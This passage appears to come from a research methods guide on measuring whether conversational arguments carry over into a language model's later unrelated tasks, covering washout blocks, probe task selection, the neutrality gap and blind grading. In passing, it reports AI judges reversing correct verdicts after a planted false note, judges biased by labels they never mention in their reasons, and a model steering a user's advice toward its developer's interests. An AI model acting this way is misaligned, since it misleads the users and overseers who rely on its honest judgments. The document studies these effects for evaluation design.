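A shift that persists for many turns can look like a settled opinion. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that ordinary drift can level off too. At each turn, they measured how far a model's probabilities for the next words were from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. In conversations of about eight to ten turns, the distance D fluctuated around a level specific to each model instead of growing steadily. They estimated that level by fitting

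D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise.

If b is negative, a large distance tends to shrink, and the predicted change is zero at D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, D* was 20.4 without intervention and 17.6 when the conversation included reminders of the user's goal.

The negative slope is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back, because the conversations were short and random variation also makes an unusually high measurement likely to be followed by a lower one. The levelling-off still matters for carryover, because a change that stays the same size from turn 5 to turn 10 may be drift that has settled. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that belief shifts on some topics kept growing with the length of the reading, so the shape of the curve can't identify a stance.

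### Building the experiment

Experimenters need to match tokens and turns separately. If the strict argument takes 40 turns and 20,000 tokens, a single 20,000-token document matches only its tokens, and 40 one-line exchanges match only its turns. The experimenter can run neutral filler in all four combinations of 4 or 40 turns and 2,000 or 20,000 tokens to see whether the number of turns or tokens changes the budget. The main matched text should then match the argument in both, and also in the number of tokens written by the model. The tested model's own tokeniser is best for counting, because texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

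The position of the argument and its distance from the budget are easy to confuse. In a conversation of fixed length, moving the argument earlier also moves it further from the probe task. The solution is to vary the text before the argument (a) and the text after it (d) independently, and to calculate

Δ(a, d) = Y(strict; a, d) − Y(matched; a, d).

Using either 0 or 20,000 tokens in each place gives four versions. Comparing Δ(0, 0) with Δ(20,000, 0) shows the effect of earlier text at the same distance. Comparing Δ(20,000, 0) with Δ(0, 20,000) shows the effect of distance at the same total length. *DelusionEval* used only samples with exactly the intended number of earlier messages, which avoids counting short conversations as long ones.

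The text after the argument can serve as a washout block. In a drug trial, a washout is a period without treatment that lets the first drug leave the body. The argument stays in the model's context window, so a washout for a model tests only whether the effect survives distance and distraction. The block should consist of factual questions and replies that are identical in every condition. Replies written by the model itself may carry traces of the argument closer to the budget.

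In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) put a washout of eight unrelated questions and answers between persuasion and a final check of the model's position. With GPT-4.1 Nano, the changed position survived in 63 to 69 per cent of trials, depending on the persuasion tactic, compared with 52 per cent in the baseline with no tactic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline figure was 87 per cent, higher than for any of the tactics. Survival through a washout is therefore weak evidence of a tactic's lasting effect until the experimenter subtracts the result of a comparison condition with the same washout.

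Each probe task should have its own branch of the conversation, so that no answer can influence another. The experimenter saves the conversation after the washout, gives the budget task to one copy and the bridge ranking to another, and then discards both copies. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ContextEcho* to test coding sessions at several points, up to 12 in a session of 9,643 steps, without disturbing the sessions themselves. But branches from one conversation share its history, so the experiment also needs many separate inductions and an analysis that allows for repeated items.

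Ding and colleagues also found that real sessions made models more willing to state personal preferences, such as a favourite programming language, than meaningless filler with the same number of characters and turns did. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a comparable effect. The change therefore came from real coding work in general, which a comparison with filler alone would not have shown.

If the probes have to share a conversation, their order should be random, and no probe should always follow the budget. In Temkit's follow-up, the models judged good items first and bad ones last, and the share of "no" answers rose from 7 to 100 per cent. Because the order was fixed, that rise could come from the accumulating answers or from the items getting worse. Randomising the order of the runs helps even with separate branches, because a provider may update a model during the experiment.

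### Reading the results

The table assumes that every version of the strict argument has a matched text with the same length, position and washout.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The animals' share rises equally after the strict argument and the matched text | A general effect of length, turns or subject |
| Neutral filler raises the share only when it has many turns | An effect of the form of the conversation |
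| The share rises with length in every condition, but not when the request repeats the system prompt | A fading instruction |
| Δ is the same near the budget and far from it | Recency is unlikely. A stance is possible, but so is an effect that levels off early, so the mirror condition has to decide |
| Δ is large near the budget and small far from it | Recency, priming, or a stance whose supporting text has lost influence |
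| Δ appears on a fresh branch but not when the first budget is in the window | The earlier answer is holding the budget in place |

A shift that fades with distance is not necessarily priming. A stance formed in a conversation exists only through the text of that conversation, and any earlier text can lose its effect on the model, even system prompt instructions that it followed at first.

The experimenter can compare how quickly the effects of an argument and a plain instruction fade. In a separate set of runs, the experimenter replaces the argument with an instruction of the same length to favour animals in the budget, and measures its effect at both distances. Suppose the instruction adds 3 percentage points nearby and 1.8 after the washout, keeping 60 per cent of its effect. If the strict argument's Δ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it has also kept 60 per cent, and the decay gives no reason to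 prefer priming as the explanation. If Δ falls to 0.05, it has kept only 10 per cent. That favours priming or recency, though a weakly held stance could fade in the same way.

Asking the model for its position in a separate branch, at the same distance, helps to interpret the second case. If the model no longer supports the strict view after the washout, the stance itself may have faded, and the missing budget effect is little evidence of what the stance did earlier. If the model still supports the view but the budget has returned to normal, the stated position has outlasted its effect on the task, and any claim of stance transfer must be limited to tasks that come soon after the argument.

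## Choosing and validating unrelated probe tasks

The controls so far apply to the text around the budget request, but the task itself also determines which explanations a shift can support. A budget with a line for the pound is so close to the argument that topic priming can change it, so an experimenter using only this task cannot rule out priming. Ranking bridges is unrelated enough to avoid most of that priming, but the strict view gives the model no reason to rank them differently. Used alone, this task would probably show no shift even if the model had fully adopted the strict view.

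### A graded set of tasks

Experimenters can use several tasks that are progressively less related to the argument and predict the direction of the effect on each before running any of them.

| Link to the argument | Probe task | After the strict argument | After the opposite argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | Say whether a city may make animals suffer for convenience | "No" more often | "Yes" more often |
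| Same topic | Choose between cheap glue traps and dearer mouse-proofing for the town hall | Mouse-proofing more often | Glue traps more often |
| Same underlying value | Decide whether noisy roadworks may run all night beside a care home, to spare drivers a daytime closure | Permission less often | No clear prediction |
| No link | Rank ten bridges for repair from their inspection reports | No change | No change |

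Asking about the animals directly only checks whether the induction worked. The tool-choice tasks that Geng and colleagues matched to their debate topics belong in the second row, with the glue traps.

The care home task is the most informative and the hardest to get right. Its prediction holds only if the argument was based on the principle that convenience does not justify suffering. If the argument was based on the city's legal duties to animals, the care home task is unrelated to it. The opposite argument supports no prediction here, because someone may put human convenience before animals on the grounds that people matter more, which is no reason to keep the residents awake. A mirror condition for this task would have to argue that convenience justifies some suffering, whoever suffers.

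Some evidence suggests that a value can spread this far. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small Llama model on synthetic documents that linked compassion for animals with being a good AI assistant. The model then showed more compassion towards people as well. But the documents deliberately repeated phrases such as "sentient beings", which cover people too, so the wording may have caused part of the effect. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that later training on coding preserved general moral reasoning better than training on helpfulness did, but only in English. The corresponding difference in compassion for animals appeared in every language tested. An experimenter who asks for the budget in Portuguese should therefore not assume that the care-home prediction still holds. Both studies changed the model's parameters, so they provide little evidence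 about the effect of an hour of conversation.

Predictions about distant tasks are often wrong. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) induced 24 traits one at a time, using system prompts, examples in the context window and two kinds of training. They then measured all the other traits. Training a model to be cooperative, for example, made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to forecast the effects of fine-tuning from descriptions of the traits, and its best forecasts correlated at about 0.35 with the results. Predictions based on correlations between similar traits in people did about as well (0.32). Running the same training on other models predicted the results much better (0.71), which suggests that a pilot experiment predicts transfer better than intuition does.

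Distant effects are also small. The change in another trait was typically about a quarter of the change in the induced one (median ratio 0.27). If outcomes are equally noisy, detecting an effect 0.27 times as large with the same reliability takes about 14 times as many runs (1/0.27² ≈ 14), so a sample large enough for the glue traps may be far too small for the care home.

### The neutrality gap

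A model's answers on a probe task can also change because it has learned from its training text that people with one trait tend to have another. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, studied this by asking models to choose on behalf of a described user. The prompt described the user as preferring either variable outcomes or stable ones of equal expected value. The model then chose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one with the same price, fit and grip. Changing the user's risk preference changed the model's choice, even though attitude to risk is no reason to prefer either colour.

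If the prompt leaves the user's taste in colour unstated, guessing that a risk-taker likes bright colours is not exactly a mistake. The researchers therefore added two further conditions. One stated a colour preference, and the other said that the user had "no consistent leaning" in colour saturation. They measured the effect of the risk description by the total variation distance,

S = ½ Σ |P(option | risk-seeking) − P(option | cautious)|,

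where the sum runs over the options. Suppose that the model picks tangerine with probability 0.70 for the risk-seeking user and 0.45 for the cautious one. Then S = ½(|0.70 − 0.45| + |0.30 − 0.55|) = 0.25, which is above the study's threshold of 0.15. A user without a preference need not pick each colour half the time. If the model picks tangerine with probability 0.90 for both users, S is zero.

Ren and colleagues calculated S separately for each order of the options before averaging, so a shift of +0.25 in one order and −0.25 in the other averages to 0.25 instead of 0. This makes S good at detecting leakage, but S doesn't show the direction of a shift, so a test for stance transfer also needs the signed difference.

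The main test used five open models and 477 test worlds, each a question combined with randomly drawn settings. Some worlds paired risk with colour, and others paired patience (waiting for a larger reward) with a taste for audible feedback from devices. When the prompt stated a strong preference on colour or sound, at most 3.6 per cent of worlds exceeded the threshold. When it declared that the user had no preference, between 37.7 and 76.3 per cent exceeded it, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. In 1,237 of the 1,240 cases where the choice shifted substantially both with and without the declaration of no preference, it shifted in the same direction, so declaring neutrality mostly left the original association in place.

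The 477 worlds reuse only 40 question texts, so they are not 477 independent tests. Under declared neutrality, 20 to 34 of the 40 texts exceeded the threshold on average, which is still a large failure. A second test used 160 new questions, 40 for each pair of attributes. The table shows how many questions had a shift in choice of more than 0.15 even though the prompt declared no preference.

| Model | Risk and vivid colour | Risk and red or blue | Patience and sound | Patience and page layout |
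|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 40 | 3 | 31 | 8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 0 | 12 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40 | 39 | 13 | 38 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 40 | 18 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 40 | 33 | 30 | 4 |

A user's patience affects the choice between a horizontal and a vertical layout on all 40 questions for OLMo but on only 4 for Qwen3.5. Few people would have guessed that this effect exists or that it differs so much between models. Experimenters therefore have to measure the association on the model under test, because they cannot establish that a task is unrelated by reasoning alone.

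A model that ignored the risk description would have a perfect S of zero. To rule this out, the researchers paired the same descriptions with a task on which risk should matter, such as choosing between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales. This positive control measures target efficacy, which is the change in the probability of the matching choice when the risk description is reversed. Target efficacy stayed at its original level when the prompt included a statement of neutrality about colour. However, stating a colour preference to counter the unwanted effect also weakened the intended one. Saying that the user liked muted finishes reduced Qwen3 32B's target efficacy to 82 per cent of its original value.

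Asking the model whether it understood the prompt would not have revealed the problem. In 515 of 800 tests on the new questions, a model correctly identified the declared neutrality at least 90 per cent of the time but still shifted its choices by more than 0.15.

Irrelevant details can distort a result that looks sound. In 60 investment decisions, the prompt said that the colours of the brochures were random and that the user had no colour preference. Reversing the user's attitude to risk changed the probability of choosing the riskier fund by an average of 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure and 69.5 points when it had the muted one. The 25.5-point difference came mainly from three of the five models. Balancing the colours across runs removed the bias towards one pairing, but the balanced estimate was still too low in four models. Leaving such details out of the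 probe task is safer.

### Where the association enters

The risk description could affect the colour choice by two routes. The model might mix the description into the declaration of neutrality while processing the prompt, or it might attend to the description directly while comparing the options. Ren and colleagues masked attention on each route in turn. Masking the first route raised the average S from 0.328 to 0.404, with increases in four of the five models (the main text gives three, but the published figures show four). Masking the second lowered the average to 0.065, with falls of 72.1 to 87.8 per cent across the models.

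The model uses the same route when risk is relevant. Masking the 20 per cent of attention heads that contributed most reduced S to 0.096 but also cut target efficacy by about half. Masking all the heads left only 3 per cent of target efficacy.

When a colour preference is stated, the model still attends to the risk description, but the preference favours one option so strongly that risk can no longer change the outcome. The bridge-ranking task could have the same problem. If the inspection reports make the right order obvious, the ranking will stay the same under almost any amount of leakage, so a stable ranking will be little evidence that leakage is absent.

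Several results suggest that the shifts come from learned associations. An invented label, "DAX-7", introduced only through examples of users choosing variable outcomes, shifted style choices as much as the words "risk-seeking" did. Versions of the models without chat training showed similar shifts on the same items. Prompt examples that paired risk-taking with the opposite tastes reversed the effect in all five models, though in Gemma the reversal was too small to be reliable.

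In the city experiment, funding for bicycle lanes would be a risky choice of distant probe, because people who write in defence of animals may also tend to write in favour of cycling. If the model gave more money to bicycle lanes after the strict argument, the result would look like far-reaching transfer, but the model may only have produced a budget typical of people who make that argument.

A shift on an unrelated probe task is not evidence that the model adopted a view, because a description of someone else's view can produce the same shift. This holds even if human stances also cluster, so that a person persuaded to care about animal welfare may well take up cycling. The study's percentages do not apply directly to persuasion, since the models were choosing for a described user and nobody had tried to change the models' position. The mechanism could operate in any conversation that shows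 what sort of person holds a view.

### Beliefs trained through first-person reactions

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* provides a more favourable case for unrelated tasks. The researchers changed the models' parameters rather than their conversations, fine-tuning them on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from one of six beliefs about the self. The beliefs formed three pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.

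The table gives the difference between the negative and the positive belief in percentage points, as a range over five sets of trained models. Bold type marks the pair that the researchers assigned to the task in advance, expecting it to show the largest effect.

| Task | Worth | Connection | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of one's own | **−15.3 to −6.9** | −6.2 to −0.6 | −7.9 to −1.7 |
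| Answering "I don't know" | +0.8 to +7.4 | −0.6 to +6.2 | **+6.8 to +15.8** |
| Stopping after being told an answer was wrong | +1.9 to +12.5 | +0.1 to +9.8 | **+9.2 to +13.9** |
| Accepting an unfavourable division | **−18.5 to −0.2** | −13.9 to −1.1 | −26.1 to −18.0 |
| Factual accuracy (negative control) | −5.5 to −1.5 | −1.5 to +2.5 | −4.0 to −0.5 |

The results for "I don't know" are the most convincing. The competence pair had the largest effect in every set, and a difference in knowledge doesn't explain it. When "I don't know" was added as an option to questions that both versions had answered correctly without it, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the other versions.

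In the Llama and Gemma models, both the competence and worth pairs affected how often a model stopped after being told that an answer was wrong. The "incapable" models stopped more often than the "capable" ones by 9.2 to 13.9 points, as predicted, but the worth pair produced a difference of 11.1 to 12.5 points in Llama and Gemma. In one Llama set, the competence difference was larger by only 0.3 points. Testing competence alone would have hidden this overlap. The effect was much more specific in Qwen3 8B, at 9.2 points for competence and 1.9 for worth.

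Models with positive beliefs accepted an unfavourable division more often, contrary to the prediction. Beliefs about competence had a larger effect than beliefs about worth. Factual accuracy, the negative control, barely changed in Llama and Gemma but was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower for the negative beliefs in Qwen3 8B. The largest difference is 11 answers out of 200, so this may be noise or slight general damage from the training.

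The study also tried putting the belief in the prompt, which is closer to a conversation. The next table compares the effects of training and of a single sentence stating the belief for the assigned pair.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need | −12.6 / −11.1 | −15.3 / −9.1 | −6.9 / −10.4 | −15.0 / −16.5 |
| "I don't know" | +6.8 / +2.6 | +15.8 / +2.2 | +11.9 / +7.0 | +4.8 / +8.5 |
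| Stopping | +12.8 / +10.5 | +9.2 / +2.6 | +11.7 / +12.5 | +11.8 / +13.7 |
| Giving up on hard problems | +13.0 / +33.5 | +20.9 / +32.0 | +10.0 / +33.9 | +10.5 / +21.2 |

*Each cell gives the effect of training / the effect of one sentence, in percentage points.*

The sentence moved behaviour in the same direction as training in all 16 cases, and at least as far in 9. By the study's judgement, prompts reproduced 14 of the 16 effects when longer prompts are included, and both exceptions were in Qwen3 8B. The study concludes that the behaviour follows from the belief rather than from fine-tuning itself.

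The result of a carryover experiment could also reflect role-play, because a sentence stating a belief is also an instruction to play someone who holds it. The study's questionnaire gives some support to this explanation. After training, models chose replies that expressed the trained belief even when the analysis controlled for how similar those replies were to the training text. When the belief came from a description in the prompt, the same adjustment reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.02. The analysis was exploratory and did not cover the behavioural tasks, but it suggests that a belief stated in the prompt can produce the same replies as a trained belief through similarity of meaning alone.

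Hunter and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about applying findings from training to conversation. The side effects of system prompts correlated with those of fine-tuning at 0.58, but the side effects of examples placed in the context window of Qwen3.5 9B correlated with them at only 0.16.

### A checklist for the probe tasks

1. Test the associations before the study. In a new conversation, say in one sentence that the city's treasurer holds the strict view, and ask the model to do every probe task on the treasurer's behalf. Repeat this with the opposite view and with an irrelevant description, such as a punctual treasurer. Suppose the strict description adds 2 points to the animals' share and 1 point to bicycle lanes. If the real argument, compared with matched text, adds 0.5 and 0.25, the proportions are the same and association could explain both. If it adds 0.5 to animals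 and nothing to bicycle lanes, the result is more selective than the association. Adding "the treasurer has no view on cycling" to the request is not a remedy, as the neutrality gap shows.

2. Include a positive control for every task that should move. A direct instruction to favour animals will do. If the glue-trap decision does not respond even to that, its failure to respond to the argument means nothing. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs in which the induced trait itself had hardly changed. In a carryover experiment, it is risky to drop the individual conversations in which the model resisted the argument, because the remaining ones are no longer comparable with a full set of matched conversations. The main analysis should keep them all.

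3. Choose negative-control tasks that leakage could actually change. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, borrow the idea from epidemiology to test simulated survey respondents, whose race or citizenship should not depend on a leading statement they have just read. They require that the treatment has no causal effect on the control outcome and that the outcome is sensitive to the hidden change one is worried about. Some of their demographic questions met only the first requirement, and barely moved while other results suggested that the simulated people were changing. For the city, a new bus route needs a name, and the strict view has no bearing on it, but priming by topic might produce the "Otter Line". A user who insists on a wrong total for the library's accounts would reveal a habit of giving in. The bridges should include several with almost equal reports,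 so that the ranking has some freedom to change.

4. Allow for chance when measuring leakage. Total variation cannot be negative, so sampling noise pushes it above zero. If two conditions both produce a given answer half the time, 30 runs of each will differ by about 0.10 on average, and 5 runs of each by about 0.25. Ren and colleagues avoided this by reading the models' probabilities directly. An experimenter who can only sample answers should compare two batches from the same condition to see how large S is without any leakage.

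5. Leave room for movement in both directions. In eight commercial models, describing a user as cautious seemed to have no effect on choices of style, because the baseline description already said that the user preferred safe options. When Ren and colleagues removed the baseline's statements about risk and safety in six open models, the same description lowered the share of vivid choices by 10 to 46 percentage points, compared with at most 2 before. The animals' 4 per cent of the budget has the same defect, since it can rise a long way but fall by only 4 points. A better task would set the price of mouse-proofing so that a model in a fresh conversation chooses it about half the time. Scores that depend on the quality of the writing bring in the grader's judgement as well, so they need controls of their own.

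6. Treat refusals as an outcome. Suppose that 20 of 100 models refuse to write a budget after the strict argument because it includes money for poisoning pigeons, and that the other 80 give animals 6.5 per cent on average. After the matched text, nobody refuses and the average is also 6.5. Dropping the refusals leaves no difference. But if the 20 would otherwise have given animals 9 per cent, the full average would have been (80 × 6.5 + 20 × 9)/100 = 7, and the missing half point is the whole effect. The refusals may also be the clearest sign of the stance. Scoring them all as failures is no better, since it would count a principled refusal as a lack of concern. Brazilek and Tidmarsh designed their animal-welfare test so that a model that simply refuses to engage scores poorly, which suits a test of moral reasoning but could reverse the sign of a carryover effect. The refusal rate should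 therefore appear separately for every condition and task, including the negative controls, where a high rate can hide leakage by replacing the answers that would have revealed it.

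## Grading written outputs blind

Suppose that, after the hour of argument about animals, the user asks the model for a two-page plan for the city's summer fair. If the strict view is right, the plan will leave out pony rides and goldfish prizes. Software can extract the animals' share of a budget, but a person has to read and judge the plan. A grader who expects the argument to have worked may find signs of it in any plan. Blind grading prevents this by hiding from the grader which condition produced the plan, along with any clues that would reveal it.

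### Why writing is sensitive and easy to misgrade

Essays, stories and plans are attractive probes because the instructions leave many choices to the model, and a stance can affect any of them. Tests with correct answers leave fewer choices open. According to Ackerman's post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, urging models to give their absolute best effort improved several kinds of writing but did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. However, having more open choices also makes writing sensitive to priming and gives graders more to disagree about.

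A grader who sees the conversation knows what to expect from the output. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges tools for checking another agent's work, then added a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In the two Claude judges, 67 to 75 per cent of these reversals came after an investigation that had reached the correct conclusion. A note that named a source but contained no claim had about the same effect as a placebo note of equal length. A transcript in which the model accepts the strict view is closer to the note with the false verdict, because a grader can easily infer from it what the fair plan should contain.

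*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that completely irrelevant context barely affected most safety judges. But even a relevant task description can mislead a judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model checking answers for errors flagged 54 per cent of correct answers when it saw the question and 20 per cent when it saw only the answer.

A grader who can't see the conversation may still recognise the condition from phrases the plan takes from it, such as "humane crowd control", and score the rest of the plan accordingly. The grader's explanation is unlikely to reveal this. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of texts and then swapped them. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two stories 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were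 reversed, and it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. The paper describes the bias as stronger for creative writing than for factual answers, but its figures for date labels show a smaller shift on stories than on factual answers in the five other models.

Length is harder to hide from a judge than vocabulary. Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found a preference for wordier versions of the same answer. If the strict argument makes the fair plan longer, the plan's quality score may rise or fall depending on the judge.

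### A blind test of preferences and quality

The best example of a blind procedure to follow is in Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which tests whether language models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The researchers asked seven models to choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or one cockroach, and fitted a ranking for each model and type of outcome. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for checking.

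The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The procedure had five steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in what a sponsor will fund if the text wins a competition. One outcome comes from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third.
2. Tell the model to leave the competition and the sponsor out of its text.
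3. Show the judges only the task and the two texts.
4. Have them judge every pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first text cancels out.
5. Take the majority verdict of three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 mini) and exclude ties.

The researchers used the same procedure for three other contrasts. The table gives the percentage of non-tied pairs won by the text named first.

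| Contrast | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Direct instruction to make the maximum effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

Preferred outcomes therefore made no detectable difference to quality. GPT-5 mini judged texts by GPT-5.4 mini, but bias toward its own model family is a minor concern because the same model wrote both texts in every pair.

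Excluding ties makes differences look larger. In the first contrast, only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs had a winner, which is 46 per cent. If *w* is the win rate and *t* the share of ties, the net advantage over all pairs is

(2w − 1)(1 − t).

This gives about 0.024 × 0.46 = 0.011, or one pair in a hundred, and about three in a hundred at the top of the interval. These figures are approximate because the published averages weight each combination of model, task and outcome type equally. The definition of a tie is also unclear, because the paper describes a majority vote, whereas Ackerman's post describes its results for the same contrast as covering only pairs on which the judges were unanimous.

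### Why the positive control makes the null informative

A result of 51.2 per cent on its own could mean that preferences don't motivate the models. It could also mean that the models cannot vary the quality of their outputs on these tasks, that the judges cannot detect the variation, or that the models ignore what the prompt says about sponsors.

The effort instruction is a positive control for the models and the judges. It reliably improved on the ordinary texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to write better and the judges could detect the improvement. When Zhou and Ackerman compared preferred outcomes with the same baseline, the preferred side won only 48.6 per cent of the time. The results for harmful causes, such as funding ethnically targeted bioweapons, show that the models did not simply ignore the sponsor. However, an alarming sentence might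 have affected the writing through its tone, and the researchers had to filter out refusals first.

A positive control shows only that the grading can detect effects of roughly the control's size. A stance induced by conversation will probably have a weaker effect than an explicit order to try harder, so the weaker "world-class" contrast is a useful control. It had a win rate of 61.2 per cent overall but a reliable effect in only 10 of the 28 combinations. Finding no reliable effect of preferred outcomes in any of the 28 would therefore be weak evidence on its own. The pooled interval for preferred outcomes is more convincing because it excludes win rates above 53.6 per cent.

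The judges may also have rewarded length, since they tended to favour longer texts and the effort instruction made essays 17 words longer and incident reports 66 words longer. But another model, which saw neither the conditions nor the verdicts, also rated the essays written with the effort instruction as having deeper arguments, and the difference remained after adjusting for length. Essays written for preferred and dispreferred outcomes differed in length by only 0.3 words.

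One reader of Ackerman's post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and changed the writing, and that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. The reply is reasonable, but a harmful cause may change a model's writing even when the scenario is obviously fake.

The study suggests that the quality of a summer fair plan is a poor measure of stance, because a model might hold the strict view and still write an equally good plan for a fair with ponies.

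### Preferences that appear in advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what models recommend and how well they perform. They measured five models' preferences among 72 entities that could receive donations, then tested behaviour in separate queries so that the earlier answers could not prime the later ones.

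The models' donation advice to users closely followed their own preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 for pairwise choices. This is a modest form of transfer, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The models also refused more often when the choice involved entities they liked less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

When a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no significant relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. There was no significant effect on longer tasks with tools, but Slama and colleagues tested only ten entities on them and warn that they could have missed a small effect. Reading questions need no grader,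 which removes one source of error, but they leave a model little room to express a preference.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict these results. They asked five models how motivated they were to do various tasks, and the ratings correlated with judged performance at 0.33 to 0.41. But these correlations compare different tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task fixed. Ackerman suggests that a model's reported liking for a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. Nahum and colleagues also found that telling models there was no point in trying lowered their performance, but that is close to an instruction.

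Values can affect the content of a text without affecting its quality. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user ask for research relevant to leaving an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on reshaping dull jobs in 50 per cent of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15 per cent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. On a scale from 0 (stay) to 100 (leave), a judge gave the summaries of that paper an average of 60 in the first case and 53 in the second. Most readers would call both replies competent. A grader who looked only at how the replies described each paper would also miss the larger change, which was in the choice of papers.

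### Can a reader guess the condition?

Hiding the conversation from the grader doesn't guarantee blindness, because the text itself may reveal the condition. Holtzman and West provide a way to measure this. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to say which one belonged to a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

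| Model | Correct choice when told not to reveal the word | When told to avoid all associations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

As with semantic leakage from ordinary prompts, the clues were in the settings and imagery, not in the word itself. The second column shows why a score far below 50 per cent is also informative. Models that avoided a word wrote stories so unlike it that the guesser was usually wrong, so reversing its answers would usually make them correct.

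The significance tests make the exact rates look more certain than they are. The 420 choices for each model come from only 15 stories, paired in every possible way, so one misleading story affects many of the choices. GPT-5.4's 41.9 per cent, for instance, includes words that the guesser always identified and one that it never did, so the low score may reflect a few odd stories.

Accuracy also depends on the form of the text. Guessers identified the secret from short jokes 46 to 55 per cent of the time, partly because Claude Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For five-paragraph essays, accuracy was clearly above chance only on Llama's. The guesser matters as well. Opus identified DeepSeek's secrets 87 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek identified its own 78 per cent of the time. A blinding test should therefore use the kind of text that will be graded and a guesser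 at least as capable as the grader.

For the summer fair, the guesser would see one plan written after the strict argument and another written after the matched conversation, and would have to say which followed the strict argument. Each pair should appear in both orders, because some models favour a position. DeepSeek chose the first story 76 per cent of the time when the researchers used only one order. A pair scores 1 if the guesser is right in both orders, 0.5 if it is right in one and 0 if it is wrong in both. If *G* is the average over *n* pairs that share no plans, its 95 per cent margin of error is at most about

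0.98 / √n.

With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so G = 0.64 shows that the grading is not blind. G = 0.52 would be inconclusive because the true rate could be 0.60. With 400 pairs, the margin falls to about 5 points.

If the strict argument removes the ponies from the fair, a guesser can identify the condition from their absence. A successful guess therefore shows that the grading is not blind, but it doesn't show that the result is false. It helps to run the same test on a written negative control, such as a report on the ten bridges. The strict view should leave no trace in that report, so a guesser who identifies the condition from it must be using leakage.

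The experimenter can also measure how much knowing the condition would change graders' scores, by adapting the swapped labels used by Marioriyad and colleagues. Graders score the same set of plans in two separate sessions, once with a note saying that each plan followed a discussion of animal welfare and once with a note saying that it followed a discussion of city planning. Suppose the average stance score is 0.1 points higher with the animal-welfare note, on a seven-point scale, and the original difference between conditions was 0.8. Graders' expectations are then unlikely to explain much of the result, since graders who guess the condition from the text are usually less certain than graders who read it in a note. If the note instead raises the average by 0.7, the original difference is almost no evidence of a stance.

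### A grading procedure

1. **Fix the rubric first.** The experimenter writes the scoring guide before anyone reads a plan from the main runs, and tests it on plans from a pilot. It should list the decisions that count towards stance, such as rides, prizes, food and fireworks, and state how graders handle ties.

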